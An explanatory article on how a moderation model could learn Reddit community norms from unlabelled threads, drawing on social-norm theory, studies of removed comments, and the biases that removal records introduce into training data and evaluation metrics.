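# Learning community norms from unlabelled conversation for content moderation

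## Norms, rules and moderation on Reddit

Content moderation means deciding which posts and comments stay on a website. The same comment can call for different decisions in different communities. In most online discussions, a comment that says only "thank you" is ordinary politeness, but on Reddit, a site made up of many thousands of separate forums, moderators in some forums seem to remove it. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) found this pattern in r/AskReddit and r/askscience, two question-and-answer forums, and in two wider groups of forums that include r/explainlikeimfive and r/videos. They inferred it from programs they had trained on 2.8 million removed comments and did not count removed thank-yous directly, so it is a well-grounded guess about what moderators did in 2016 and 2017. They suggest that a thank-you serves the two people in the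 exchange but adds little for other readers.

A newcomer to r/askscience could learn that bare thank-yous are unwelcome by reading the posted rules (if they mention it), by having a moderator remove a comment, or by noticing over time that nobody there writes them. Some researchers hope that a computer model could learn such norms from very large numbers of ordinary threads alone, without anyone marking the comments that broke a norm. Whether this can work depends on what a norm is and how much of it shows up in a thread.

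### Norms, rules and sanctions

A norm is a shared expectation in a group about how members should behave, whether or not anyone has written it down. A rule is a norm that a community or its moderators have published. For instance, r/askscience has a published rule against personal anecdotes. According to Chandrasekharan and colleagues, moderators of r/AskReddit removed comments that cited Wikipedia as a source, although no written rule forbade it. Moderators sometimes enforce a norm for a while without announcing it, then publish it as a rule. At the time of that work, about half of all Reddit forums had no explicit rules.

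A sanction is any response that penalises a violation, from a critical reply or a downvote to removal of the comment or a ban on its author. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) also uses the term "positive sanctions" for rewards such as praise and status. If moderators act on violations of a norm, it is an enforced norm.

Some theorists go further and define norms by their sanctions. On that view, a norm is nothing more than a regular behaviour that people are punished for departing from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) lists several problems with this. Anthropologists have described social norms that carry no sanctions. People often follow a norm even when they are completely anonymous and nobody could catch them breaking it. And an observer can't always tell which acts are sanctions, since the same act may be a punishment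 or simply what the person felt like doing. This last problem is familiar on Reddit, where a curt reply may be a reprimand or just bad manners. So a list of everything moderators removed would not cover all of a community's norms.

### What people do and what they approve of

Psychologists separate two meanings of the word "norm". A descriptive norm is what members of a group commonly do, while an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) observe in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* that people easily confuse the two, because what a group approves of is often what its members do.

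What people do can differ from what they approve of, and Cialdini and colleagues studied this with experiments on littering. In the first, they tucked a large handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car in one area of a hospital garage with no bins, then watched from hiding what 139 returning visitors did with it. They had covered the floor with wrappers, paper cups and cigarette ends for some visitors and cleaned it for the rest. Overall, 41% of people dropped the handbill on the dirty floor and 11% on the clean one. The gap was wider when an accomplice first walked past and dropped a handbill, which drew people's attention to the floor. In that case, 54% littered if the floor was dirty and 6% if it was clean, compared with 32% and 14% when the accomplice dropped nothing.

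Disapproval of littering was presumably about the same throughout. What the experimenters varied was the evidence about what other people do, and how noticeable it was. The main effect seems to be solid. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings still influenced littering, although even a single piece of litter could prompt people to drop more. (Cialdini and colleagues had predicted that one conspicuous piece on a clean path would reduce littering. In their second experiment it fell from 18% to 10%, which was not statistically significant.)

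A Reddit thread holds plenty of evidence about what members do but much less about what they approve of, and a model that learns only what is common could easily mistake it for what members approve of. In a forum where people constantly post jokes and other members are sick of them, posting jokes is the descriptive norm, but the injunctive norm is against it. Moderators also remove comments, so a later reader sees only the visible thread, which is the conversation left after removals and deletions. It may contain far fewer jokes or thank-yous than members wrote.

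### Bicchieri's account of social norms

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains social norms through beliefs. On her account, people prefer to follow a norm on the condition that they hold two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough of the relevant group follows the norm. The normative expectation is that enough of the group thinks they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't. If people lose these expectations, they stop following the norm, even if nothing else about them has changed.

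The account distinguishes between behaviours that look alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses morning tooth-brushing as an example of a regular pattern that is not a norm, because people would do it whatever their neighbours did. Putting the fork to the left of the plate is a convention, which people follow because others do, whether or not they believe others think they should. A norm of cooperation also requires people to believe that others think they should cooperate, because someone who only expects everyone else to cooperate has good reason to take advantage of them.

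Neither expectation has to match anyone's private opinion. Bicchieri imagines a group with two norms, where everybody believes that the others follow both and think both are right. Most members privately dislike one of the norms, but they keep following it because each of them takes the others' conformity as a sign of approval and stays quiet. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. An observer would record the same conduct for both norms.

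The same difficulty arises with thank-yous. Suppose that no bare thank-you ever appears in the visible threads of some forum. At least four situations could lie behind that:

- Members dislike such comments and know that other members do too.
- Hardly anyone minds them, but each member believes that the others do.
- Members are in the habit of upvoting when they are grateful, and nobody would object to a thank-you.
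- Members write thank-yous all the time, and moderators remove them.

A model that learned to predict which comments appear in these threads would learn in every case that thank-yous don't occur there. But if members just have a habit of upvoting, there is no norm against thanks, and a model that inferred one would flag comments nobody minds. If moderators remove thank-yous, they are enforcing a norm that ordinary members may not share or even know about.

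Sometimes a norm is visible only in the steps people take to get around it. The encyclopedia cites an anthropologist's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that they would not have to share what they caught. A norm of sharing influenced how they hunted, even though an observer would have seen very little sharing.

Philosophers disagree about whether a norm can rest on mistaken beliefs about other people. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood (2013), whose rival account the encyclopedia summarises, require that a significant proportion of the group holds the relevant attitude and that a significant proportion knows this. By that test, a norm that almost everyone secretly disliked would not count. The dispute affects how to judge a model that learned such a norm from a forum. Bicchieri would have to say that the model had learned something true about the group's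 norms, while Brennan and his co-authors could say it had learned a misunderstanding that the members share.

Because beliefs matter so much to norms, experimenters usually ask about them. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Krupka and Weber (2013) had people rate how socially appropriate various actions were and rewarded them for matching the most common rating, which gave them a reason to report the group's view instead of their own. Nobody asks the members of a Reddit thread for such ratings, but they sometimes reveal some of their beliefs about the group's norms when they tell each other off, apologise, or complain that a moderator has removed something.

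### How moderation works on Reddit

Reddit calls its forums subreddits and starts their names with "r/". TNW (2026) reported in August 2026 that the site had over 130 million daily visitors and more than 100,000 communities. Anyone can create a subreddit, and its moderators are unpaid members of the community. The company sets site-wide policies on content and harassment, and can ban users or whole subreddits that break them. Each subreddit may also have its own rules, which its moderators interpret and enforce.

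Ordinary members can affect what happens to a comment by voting on it or reporting it. Registered users can vote a comment up or down, which determines how prominently it appears and adds to or subtracts from the author's "karma", a score on their profile. A heavily downvoted comment is harder to find but is not removed. Voters don't give reasons, so a low score might mean that readers thought the comment broke a norm, or that they thought it was wrong or dull. When a member reports a comment, the moderators review it and either approve or remove it.

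Moderators also use software, and their most important tool has been AutoModerator, a bot that checks new posts and comments against conditions they have set, typically lists of words or patterns of characters. According to its own description, quoted in *Automation in Moderation* (Bloch-Wehba, 2021), it is for tasks "that require little or no human judgement", and human moderators can always override it. In practice, moderators rely on it heavily, as Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) found in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* by interviewing 16 moderators and working as moderators themselves for over a year. Some subreddits let it remove everything that matches a pattern, while others have it set comments aside for a person to review.

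Reddit has begun to replace part of AutoModerator. In August 2026 it widened a test of Rules Hub, which about 700 communities had tried by then. Rules Hub uses a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) to judge whether a comment goes against the intent of a rule, whereas AutoModerator, as Android Authority notes, searches for particular words and phrases. Moderators still write the rules. Reddit told Social Media Today that they also choose which rules the system enforces and whether it queues, filters or removes a suspect comment. According to TNW, Rules Hub is to take over only AutoModerator's enforcement functions, and Reddit promised to leave existing set-ups alone until moderators had helped to test the replacements. Because such a system starts from a written rule, it doesn't directly help with norms that moderators enforce but have never put into words.

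When a comment is taken down, a stub usually stays in the thread. It reads "[removed]" if a moderator, AutoModerator or a Reddit administrator took the comment down, and "[deleted]" if the author did. Chandrasekharan and colleagues confirmed the meaning of "[removed]" by talking to moderators and reading Reddit's source code. The distinction matters because "[removed]" marks a sanction, whereas authors may delete their own comments out of embarrassment, second thoughts or a wish for privacy.

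A "[removed]" stub replaces the original comment without showing whether a person or a bot removed it, or why. If moderators once set AutoModerator to remove comments consisting only of thanks, it would keep removing them whether or not any moderator still cared. Surviving comments are ambiguous too, since moderators may have approved of them or never seen them.

### Training a model on unlabelled threads

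In machine learning, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting them until the program does well at some task. For moderation, the obvious task is to sort comments into violations and acceptable comments. That takes labelled data, meaning comments that someone has correctly marked as one or the other. Labels are slow and expensive to produce, but unlabelled conversation, meaning threads in which nobody has marked the comments that broke a norm, is available in enormous quantities.

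Pretraining is a way to learn from unlabelled text. The trainer sets the model a task whose answers are already in the text, such as guessing a hidden word from the words around it. After enough guesses, the model has learned a good deal about how people write. Fine-tuning is a second round of training, on a much smaller set of labelled examples, that fits the pretrained model to a particular job such as spotting hate speech.

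The second stage mainly reuses the model's way of representing text from the first. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, a comment or a whole discussion, and training gives similar numbers to items the model treats as similar. The programs Chandrasekharan and colleagues trained used 200 numbers for each word. If "thanks a lot" and "much appreciated" have nearby embeddings, a model that learns from labelled examples that moderators remove one can predict that they also remove the other.

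In *Community Norms in the Spotlight*, Hebert, Kopp and Cohen (2026) propose pretraining a model on vast numbers of unlabelled discussions, with tasks designed to teach it each community's norms, and then fine-tuning it on labelled data for moderation. They call this a "blue sky" hypothesis and have so far supported it with one preliminary experiment.

### Scoring a moderation model

Researchers usually judge such a model by comparing its output with moderators' past decisions. Suppose members of a subreddit post 1,000 comments and the moderators remove 50. A model without access to those decisions flags 80 comments, including 40 of the 50 that the moderators removed.

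Precision is the share of flagged comments that were violations, here 40 out of 80, or 50%. Recall is the share of violations that the model flagged, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. A model can have high recall without having learned a rare norm. If just two of the 50 removals were comments that only said thank you, a model could miss both and still reach a recall of 96%.

F1 combines precision and recall in one number, which is twice their product divided by their sum. In the example, F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.8), or about 62%. Researchers prefer it to plain accuracy because accuracy means little when violations are rare. The model in the example classifies 950 of the 1,000 comments correctly, but a program that never flags anything would do equally well.

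Researchers often test classifiers on balanced data, with equal numbers of violations and acceptable comments. On such data, a program that flags every comment has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. Chandrasekharan and colleagues' classifiers averaged an F1 of 71.4% on balanced data, but comparing F1 scores somewhat understates their advantage over that program. A model with 71% precision and 71% recall on balanced data classifies 71% of the comments correctly, while the program that flags everything classifies half correctly.

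AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to models that give each comment a score without a fixed threshold for acting on it. It is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable comment. For example, if two violations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three acceptable comments score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the violation scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

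The rarity of violations does not affect AUROC, but it greatly lowers precision. A model that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable comments has a precision of 89% on balanced data. In the subreddit with 50 violations among 1,000 comments, the same model flags 40 violations and 95 acceptable comments. Its precision drops to 30%, so about seven in ten of the flags a moderator received would be mistakes.

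## Deciding whose norms the model should learn

Before collecting any threads, the builders of a moderation model have to decide what it should treat as a norm. They could choose what members commonly do, what members approve of, what the written rules say, or what moderators remove. Often the choice makes no difference. In most forums, few people post death threats, members object to them, the rules forbid them, and moderators remove them. But the four targets differ on many milder comments, such as one that says only "thank you".

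### One thank-you, four answers

Suppose that someone in r/AskReddit posts a comment saying only "thank you so much".

If the target is what members commonly do, the thank-you comment looks normal. The program that Chandrasekharan and colleagues trained on r/AskReddit probably would not have learned to flag thank-yous if members almost never posted them. However, few of these comments stay in the visible threads, so builders who choose this target also have to say whether they mean what members write or what remains after moderation.

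If the model is meant to learn what members approve of, its builders need evidence of what members think about thank-yous, such as votes. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), a study of online health communities, uses comment scores as this kind of evidence. The researchers chose ten posts with very uneven reply scores from each of five subreddits, and three people worked out what might explain the high and low scores. This method may be less useful for thank-yous, because few people read a "thank you" deep in a thread, and its score could stay close to where it started whether or not anyone minds it.

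A model that follows the written rules would allow a thank-you comment if the rules don't mention thanks. But many subreddits also ban "low-quality" comments, so somebody has to decide whether a thank-you is low quality.

Finally, if the target is what moderators remove, the comment is probably a violation in r/AskReddit and r/askscience, and acceptable in most other subreddits.

### Deviance as a label

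Sociologists argued about a similar choice decades before Reddit existed. Most research on deviance (behaviour that a group regards as breaking its rules) had tried to explain why some people break rules and others don't. In his early 1960s book *Outsiders*, Howard Becker objected that this research took the group's verdicts for granted. He argued that "deviance is not a quality of the act the person commits", and that groups create deviance by making rules, applying them to particular people and labelling those people as outsiders.

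Becker borrows a case from the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski, who studied the Trobriand Islanders. A youth of about sixteen had an affair with his mother's sister's daughter, which broke the islanders' rule against relationships within a clan. People knew about it and generally disapproved, but they did nothing. Then a rival who had wanted to marry the girl accused him of incest in front of the whole community, and the next morning the youth killed himself. Malinowski found that such affairs were not rare and that discreet couples usually faced nothing worse than gossip. People treated the youth as an offender only after the accusation, though neither the rule nor the act had changed. Similarly, Reddit moderators may never look at a comment until a member reports it.

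The people who break a rule and the people punished for breaking it are overlapping but different groups. Some offenders escape notice, and some people are blamed for things they didn't do. Who gets punished also depends on the time and the person. Becker mentions police "drives" against gambling or drugs, and studies showing that middle-class boys picked up by the police were less likely than boys from slums to be taken to the station. Moderators might likewise crack down on jokes for a month, or forgive a well-known regular for something that would get a newcomer's comment removed. A classifier given only the text of the comments could not account for why moderators treated two similar jokes differently.

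Becker also considered the idea that deviance is whatever departs from the average, which is close to taking common behaviour as the target. He rejected it because it puts redheads and left-handed people in the same category as murderers. A model that flags whatever is unusual in a forum has the same problem. It might flag a racial slur, but also a comment in verse or an expert's answer ten times longer than anyone else's.

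His book gives some support to using removals instead. Many rules exist only on paper, like the old American laws against Sunday trading that nobody had enforced for a century, though such laws can be revived, as Missouri's recently had been. Becker was mainly interested in the "actual operating rules" that people keep alive by trying to enforce them. But he also warned that when a special body enforces the formal rules, those rules may differ from what most people think appropriate. Reddit's moderators are such a body. Becker's account therefore gives builders reason to study what moderators remove, but not to assume that members agree with it.

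### What a removal record counts

In *Una nota sobre los usos de las estadísticas oficiales*, a Spanish translation of their English article, the sociologists Kitsuse and Cicourel (1963) distinguish the processes that lead people to behave in some way from the processes by which an organisation turns behaviour into a statistic. Sociologists had often used crime rates to study the first, with a brief warning that the figures were unreliable, but Kitsuse and Cicourel proposed using them to study the second. They argued that a crime rate is first of all evidence about the police and courts, and that researchers should explain it by looking at "the deviant-processing activities of those organizations".

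One of their footnotes gives an example from Cicourel's fieldwork in two southern Californian towns, each with about 100,000 people. In November 1962 the first town had 3,200 suspected or confirmed cases of juvenile delinquency and the second had about 8,000, even though the first was slightly larger and had more adult crime. But the first town had two officers working on juvenile cases and the second had five, which comes to 1,600 cases per officer in both towns. Perhaps each officer processed as many cases as one officer could. Or perhaps the second town hired more officers because its teenagers caused more trouble. Two towns are too few to tell which explanation is right, so it would be very risky to read the totals as a measure of how teenagers behaved.

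The number of comments that moderators remove depends on their activity in the same way:

removals = violations × share that moderators see × share of those that they remove + mistaken removals

Two forums of the same size can have the same number of insults removed even if members of one post twice as many. For example, members might post 200 insults a month in the first forum and 400 in the second. If moderators remove every insult they see, but see 90% of them in the first forum and only 45% in the second, they will remove 180 from each. A researcher who treats every surviving comment as acceptable would then have training data that labels 20 insults from the first forum and 220 from the second as acceptable.

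On Kitsuse and Cicourel's view, these records accurately list what the moderators removed, but they should not be read as a list of everything that broke a norm. Removal records therefore suit builders who want to predict what moderators will do, but are much weaker evidence of what a community objects to.

### Norms in 2.8 million removed comments

Chandrasekharan and colleagues used removals to identify norms across much of Reddit. Reddit hides the text of a comment once a moderator removes it, so they had to copy the comments first. From May 2016 to March 2017, they saved comments from public subreddits as people posted them and requested each one again 24 hours later. If the text had changed to "[removed]", they looked up the original in their copy.

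This gave them 4.6 million removed comments. They discarded about 100,000 that AutoModerator had written, and just over a million that were replies to other removed comments, because moderators who remove a comment often remove all the replies below it too. They also dropped non-English subreddits and any with fewer than 5,000 removed comments. That left 2.8 million comments from 100 subreddits, out of more than 41,000 in which moderators had removed something. The dataset therefore lacks small communities, which might benefit most from a model that needs few labelled examples.

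For each of the 100 subreddits, the researchers trained a separate classifier (a program that sorts comments into classes) on its removed comments and an equal number of surviving ones. The average F1 of 71.4% comes from testing the classifiers on comments that were not used in training. The researchers then ran all 100 classifiers on all 2.8 million removed comments to predict whether each subreddit's moderators would have removed the comment if someone had posted it there.

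With these predictions, they could compare how subreddits moderate rather than their topics. They used a standard clustering method to group subreddits whose classifiers tended to flag the same comments, which produced six groups of 3 to 43 subreddits and left four subreddits ungrouped. Grouping the comments by wording would mostly have reproduced topics, since a rude comment in r/nba is still about basketball. Some of the six groups mix very different topics. For example, one contains r/Android, r/atheism and r/worldnews.

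To find the norms, the researchers first collected the comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would remove. For each group, they also picked out comments that its own classifiers tended to flag and the others tended to leave alone. Software sorted each collection into topics by the words that occurred together. Three people read ten typical comments from each topic and wrote down which norm the comments seemed to break.

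They found eight macro norms, which moderators enforce across most of Reddit. These are norms against:

- misogynistic slurs
- racist or homophobic hate speech
- personal attacks
- links to pornography
- attacks on Reddit or on particular subreddits
- abusing or criticising moderators
- telling people that they are too sensitive
- opposing a subreddit's view of Donald Trump, whichever view that is

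They also found 21 meso norms, which moderators enforce across a group of subreddits, and 15 micro norms, which moderators enforce in a single subreddit. The table gives examples.

| Subreddits | Scale | What moderators seem to remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18, including r/worldnews and r/explainlikeimfive | Meso | Bare thanks, memes, jokes about "safe spaces" |
| 22, including r/science and r/AskHistorians | Meso | Jokes, personal reactions, small talk |
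| 6, including r/Overwatch and r/wow | Meso | Links to illegal live streams, offers to trade game items, personal anecdotes |
| 43, including r/politics, r/nfl and r/depression | Meso | Links to Wikipedia as evidence, general complaints, excessive hedging |
| 4, including r/nosleep and r/churning | Meso | Personal anecdotes, acknowledging a good point |
| r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool | Meso | Bare thanks, promotional spam, hostility to Muslims and immigrants |
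| r/AskReddit | Micro | Bare thanks, links to Wikipedia, references to films and television |
| r/BlackPeopleTwitter | Micro | Simple agreement, guesses about other people's motives |
| r/askscience | Micro | Bare thanks, personal anecdotes, high-school science |
| r/creepyPMs | Micro | Arguing with the person who posted, pointing out flaws in a post |

Four of the 15 micro norms, including the one on thanks, are also on the meso list, so there are 40 different norms across the three scales. A micro norm is one the researchers found by looking at a single unusual subreddit, but other subreddits may share it.

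The macro norms are the most convincing part of the results. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019) reports the same eight norms from the same data but gives the cut-off as 85 classifiers instead of 96, which suggests that the exact number matters little. Most of the eight norms are also what anyone would expect.

Some of the other norms are doubtful. One norm in the group of 43 subreddits is supposedly against talking about romantic relationships and sex, yet that group includes r/relationships and r/sex. Perhaps moderators removed many comments on these subjects for other reasons, and the classifiers picked up the subject. Another norm in this group is against disagreeing with other people's opinions, and it's hard to believe that moderators of r/politics enforce that.

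Micro norms are also hard to tell apart from classifier errors. To find those of r/askscience, the researchers looked for comments that the subreddit's own classifier would remove and nearly all the others would keep. When a classifier gets roughly three in ten comments wrong on balanced data, the comments selected this way are likely to include many errors. The people who read the comments must have filtered out some of these errors. They discarded 32 of the 100 topics they examined because they could not say what norm was at stake. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that the classifiers were noisy, that the readers did not know enough about the subreddits, or that they needed to see the thread around the removed comments.

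The researchers also could not separate AutoModerator's removals from those of human moderators, so in the data, one old AutoModerator rule against thank-yous could outweigh a hundred decisions moderators made by hand.

### Passive norms

Some norms don't appear in a removal record because nobody has broken them. Chandrasekharan and colleagues call them passive norms and give the example of television spoilers. Members of many subreddits might object to a spoiler, but if nobody has posted one in a particular subreddit, its moderators have had no spoilers to remove, and its classifier would probably let the first one through.

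Switching to another target helps only sometimes. The written rules may mention spoilers, especially if the moderators copied the rules from a similar forum. A model of common behaviour would capture the absence of spoilers, but spoilers would also be absent from a forum where nobody cares about television. Members' approval is no easier to observe, since people rarely object to things that haven't happened.

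Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that a moderation tool could borrow data from other subreddits, giving more weight to those whose classifiers usually agree with the target subreddit's own. A forum with no experience of spoilers could learn from one that has removed thousands of them. This seems sensible for norms that similar communities tend to share. But the agreement between two communities' classifiers comes from the norms that members have broken in both places, and it may be a poor guide to whether they share other norms. A gaming forum and a fan forum could treat insults the same way, while only the fans care about spoilers.

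### The rules that moderators cite

Chandrasekharan and colleagues had to guess why moderators removed each comment. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, avoided this by using removals that moderators had explained. They searched the recent comments of moderators in the 100,000 largest subreddits for replies to removed comments, and kept those that gave a rule's number or quoted its exact text. They then recovered what they could of the removed comments from an archive. Their dataset, NormVio, contains about 52,000 conversations from 3,234 subreddits. Moderators removed the last comment in about 20,000 of these conversations. The rest are similar conversations from the same posts, but moderators left their last comments up.

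Park and colleagues sorted the rules into nine types, such as incivility, spam, format and hate speech. The written rules were spread fairly evenly across these types, but most violations involved incivility and harassment. Most rules were not enforced in practice. Hate speech had received most of the attention in research on automatic moderation but accounted for only a small minority of removals. Hate speech and incivility together made up just 55% of removals. When Park and colleagues trained a model only on violations of these two types, it missed 34% of all violations. Perspective, a widely used tool that scores how toxic a comment is, missed 42%.

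The model detected every type of violation better when Park and colleagues put the subreddit's name in front of the comment. Part of this gain seems to come from learning how moderators label violations rather than from learning local norms. In r/classicwow, for example, a commenter called someone a "stupid idiot". A model that saw only the comment classed it as harassment, and the researchers counted this as an error because the moderator had cited a rule on civility. That rule also forbids harassment, and the subreddit had no separate rule about it. Once the model had the subreddit's name, it gave the moderator's label. Of the 154 false alarms for harassment that the name corrected, 106 were violations of incivility rules, so moderators had still removed those comments. Kitsuse and Cicourel noticed something similar in criminal courts, where prosecutors changed or reduced charges and the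 final record did not show what the person had done.

NormVio contains clear reasons for removals, but only for rules that moderators had written down and chose to cite. It therefore excludes unwritten norms, such as r/AskReddit's apparent ban on Wikipedia links. Good performance on NormVio is evidence that a model can learn how moderators apply their published rules, but very little evidence about whether it can learn unwritten norms.

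### The same norm, enforced differently

Two subreddits can both have a rule that says "be civil" and still remove different comments. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, studied these differences by turning each subreddit's removed comments into a scored list of words and phrases. A score near 1 means that the subreddit's moderators would probably remove a comment containing only that word or phrase. The removed comments came from Chandrasekharan and colleagues' dataset.

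To produce the scores, Kim and colleagues trained a model for each subreddit. They split every comment into two parts at random, and the model gave each part one number in favour of removal and one in favour of keeping it. The model then added up the numbers for the two parts. If the totals are *r* for removal and *k* for keeping, the probability of removal is e^*r* / (e^*r* + e^*k*). Suppose that "you asked a" scores 1 for removal and 0 for keeping, while "stupid question" scores 2 and 0. The totals are 3 and 0, so the whole comment has a 95% chance of removal. Because the model has learned to score parts of comments, it can also score "stupid question" by itself, giving an 88% chance of removal.

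Kim and colleagues tested whether such short phrases account for moderators' decisions. An ordinary language model they trained on each subreddit's full comments reached an average F1 of 0.81 and an AUROC of 0.90 on balanced data. When their own model scored a comment three words at a time and averaged the results, it reached 0.69 and 0.83. Short phrases therefore carry a lot of the information, though clearly not all of it. Kim and colleagues point out that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had not tested whether their list of norms could predict removals.

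The scores differ widely between subreddits. "Russian" scored 0.96 in r/politics, where people used it to accuse each other of being Russian spies, against an average of 0.56. "Holy shit" scored 0.84 in r/history but 0.51 in r/politics. The names of unrelated places, such as Utah, had unusually high scores in r/Games, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that its moderators are strict about staying on topic. Phrases like "should I use" scored highly in r/fantasyfootball. People tend to use them when asking for advice about their own team, and the subreddit has a rule against separate threads about that.

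Personal attacks, which Chandrasekharan and colleagues treat as a single macro norm, turned out to vary in kind. Direct insults to someone's intelligence averaged 0.84 across subreddits, while phrases that questioned a person's competence, such as "you have no idea", averaged 0.56. One subreddit tolerated blunt personal advice much more than the others did, which the researchers suspect is typical of forums where people come for advice. So even when almost all communities share a norm, a model still has to learn what each one counts as a violation.

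Phrase scores are also limited because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a phrase may predict removal without being the reason for it. "Should I use", for example, breaks no rule by itself. Their choice of comments may have made this worse, because the removed comments cover ten months but the surviving ones come only from October and November 2016. The title of a game released in early 2017 could appear often among the removed comments and hardly at all among the surviving ones, so it would score highly whatever the moderators thought of it. Some game titles did score highly in r/Games. When the researchers read the comments, they found that moderators had often removed them for criticising games companies, so timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

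### Learning not to criticise moderators

A model trained on moderators' removals also learns to protect moderators. One of Chandrasekharan and colleagues' macro norms is against abusing or criticising moderators. Their example is a comment that swears at the moderators of r/news and dares them to delete it. Such a comment would break most civility rules whoever it was aimed at, so the example doesn't show whether moderators also remove polite criticism.

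Kim and colleagues had chatbots write 50 comments that used the word "mod" without criticising moderators, then ran them through classifiers for 60 subreddits. Sixteen of the classifiers flagged all 50. Because artificial comments might have confused the classifiers, the researchers also checked real ones, and found that in 16% of subreddits moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments that mentioned "mod".

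That figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Kim and colleagues seem to have calculated it from a dataset with equal numbers of removed and surviving comments, whereas Reddit moderators typically remove about 5% of comments, or one for every 19 that survive. If the dataset has nine removed mentions of "mod" for each surviving one, the real ratio would be about nine to 19, so moderators would have removed around 32% of comments mentioning "mod", which is still about six times the usual rate.

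Other evidence suggests that plenty of criticism survives. Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, collected 263,657 removed posts and comments from 100 randomly chosen subreddits. In the average subreddit, moderators removed 102 items that did not mention moderators for each one that did. The researchers also used a language model to classify what members said about their own moderators over 18 months in 8,477 subreddits. It labelled almost 750,000 posts and comments as negative and about 175,000 as positive. (It agreed with human labels 72% of the time, so these are rough numbers.)

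These results can both be true. Members rarely mention moderators, so such comments can be a tiny share of all removals even if moderators remove a large share of those comments. Kim and colleagues also studied some of the subreddits with the most removals, whereas Weld and colleagues chose theirs at random. Most moderators probably tolerate a fair amount of criticism and a minority very little.

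A classifier may go further than the moderators did. If the moderators removed many rude comments about themselves and members seldom mentioned them politely, the word "mod" becomes a good predictor of removal, and the classifier may flag a member who is only asking how to contact a moderator. Members would then find it harder to complain about the moderation system, including the classifier's mistakes. Chandrasekharan and colleagues call this norm "problematic" and ask where members could instead challenge moderators' decisions.

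Builders don't have to accept every norm they find in the removals. They could leave comments about moderators out of the training data, send them all to a person for review, or ask moderators who want to ban criticism of themselves to publish a rule against it. Some moderators might decide against the rule if they had to put it in writing.

### What speaks for each target

The case for common behaviour is mostly practical, because unlabelled threads are plentiful. A model also has to learn what is ordinary in a forum before it can interpret anything else there. Swearing, for example, means something different in r/nfl than in r/AskHistorians. But common behaviour is the weakest of the four as a basis for removing comments, because being unusual doesn't make a comment wrong, as Becker's example of redheads shows.

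Approval has the best claim to be the community's own norm. If Bicchieri is right that a norm depends on what people believe others expect of them, a model should capture the members' expectations. These are hard to observe, and following them would sometimes be a mistake. Members of a science forum might upvote jokes that its moderators remove to keep the discussion useful, yet many of them may value the result.

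The strongest argument for written rules is fairness, since members can read a rule before they post and cite its wording to contest a removal. But not every subreddit has written rules, and a rule like "be civil" settles few difficult cases.

Removals are the natural choice if the model's job is to help moderators. They show how moderators decide real cases, there are millions of them, and researchers can measure how well a model predicts them. They are less suitable as a stand-in for what members want. Weld and colleagues found that in news forums, 48% of comments about moderators were negative where moderators removed no more than 1% of content, compared with 39% where they removed 2–3%. In other forums, 26% were negative at the lower removal rate and 33% at the higher one. These are only correlations, and members' anger may lead to removals as well as result from them, but they give no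 reason to assume that members generally support moderators' removals.

Hebert, Kopp and Cohen's proposal in effect uses more than one target, since the model learns first mostly from what members do and then from moderation decisions. The two stages should agree on personal attacks, because members often object to them in the thread, but they conflict on thank-yous in r/AskReddit. The model will have seen an enormous number of harmless thank-yous across Reddit before it sees a few labelled removals, and it will have to learn from those few that r/AskReddit is different.

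## Building the corpus: what removal takes out of the threads

In community-norm pretraining, a model learns from unlabelled conversation before it is given any moderation task. The obvious corpus, or collection of training text, is a very large number of Reddit threads. Most builders can only get these threads after moderators have removed comments from them. By then, the violations that moderators catch most reliably are nearly all gone, while those they miss or tolerate remain. A model trained on these threads could learn to treat insults as normal because moderators seldom remove them, and it could have almost no examples of a kind of comment that moderators always remove.

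How much this distorts the threads depends on what fraction of violations moderators remove. A reasonable estimate of that fraction exists for the most widely shared norms.

### How many violations stay up

*Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) estimated how many surviving comments break one of Reddit's eight macro norms, such as those against personal attacks and hate speech. The study covered 97 of the 100 subreddits in Chandrasekharan and colleagues' data, since the other three no longer existed.

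Reading comments at random would have taken too long, because most comments are harmless. The researchers trained a classifier for each of 97 subreddits and ran all of them on a random sample of 485,000 surviving comments from May 2016 to March 2017. They set a comment aside as suspicious if at least 80 classifiers flagged it. Crowd workers who had passed a short test then read 32 suspicious comments from each subreddit. Three workers judged each comment, and the majority decided whether it broke a norm. They confirmed roughly one in five as violations. One researcher also read a sample of the comments that the classifiers had let through and found that about 1% were violations.

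In one run of the estimate for r/videos, the classifiers flagged 25% of the comments, and the annotators had confirmed about 20% of the flagged comments they read, which works out to 5% of all comments. Adding 1% of the unflagged 75% brings the total to 5.75%. The researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times with randomly redrawn samples to see how much the result depended on which comments they had picked. Their final estimate was 5.95%.

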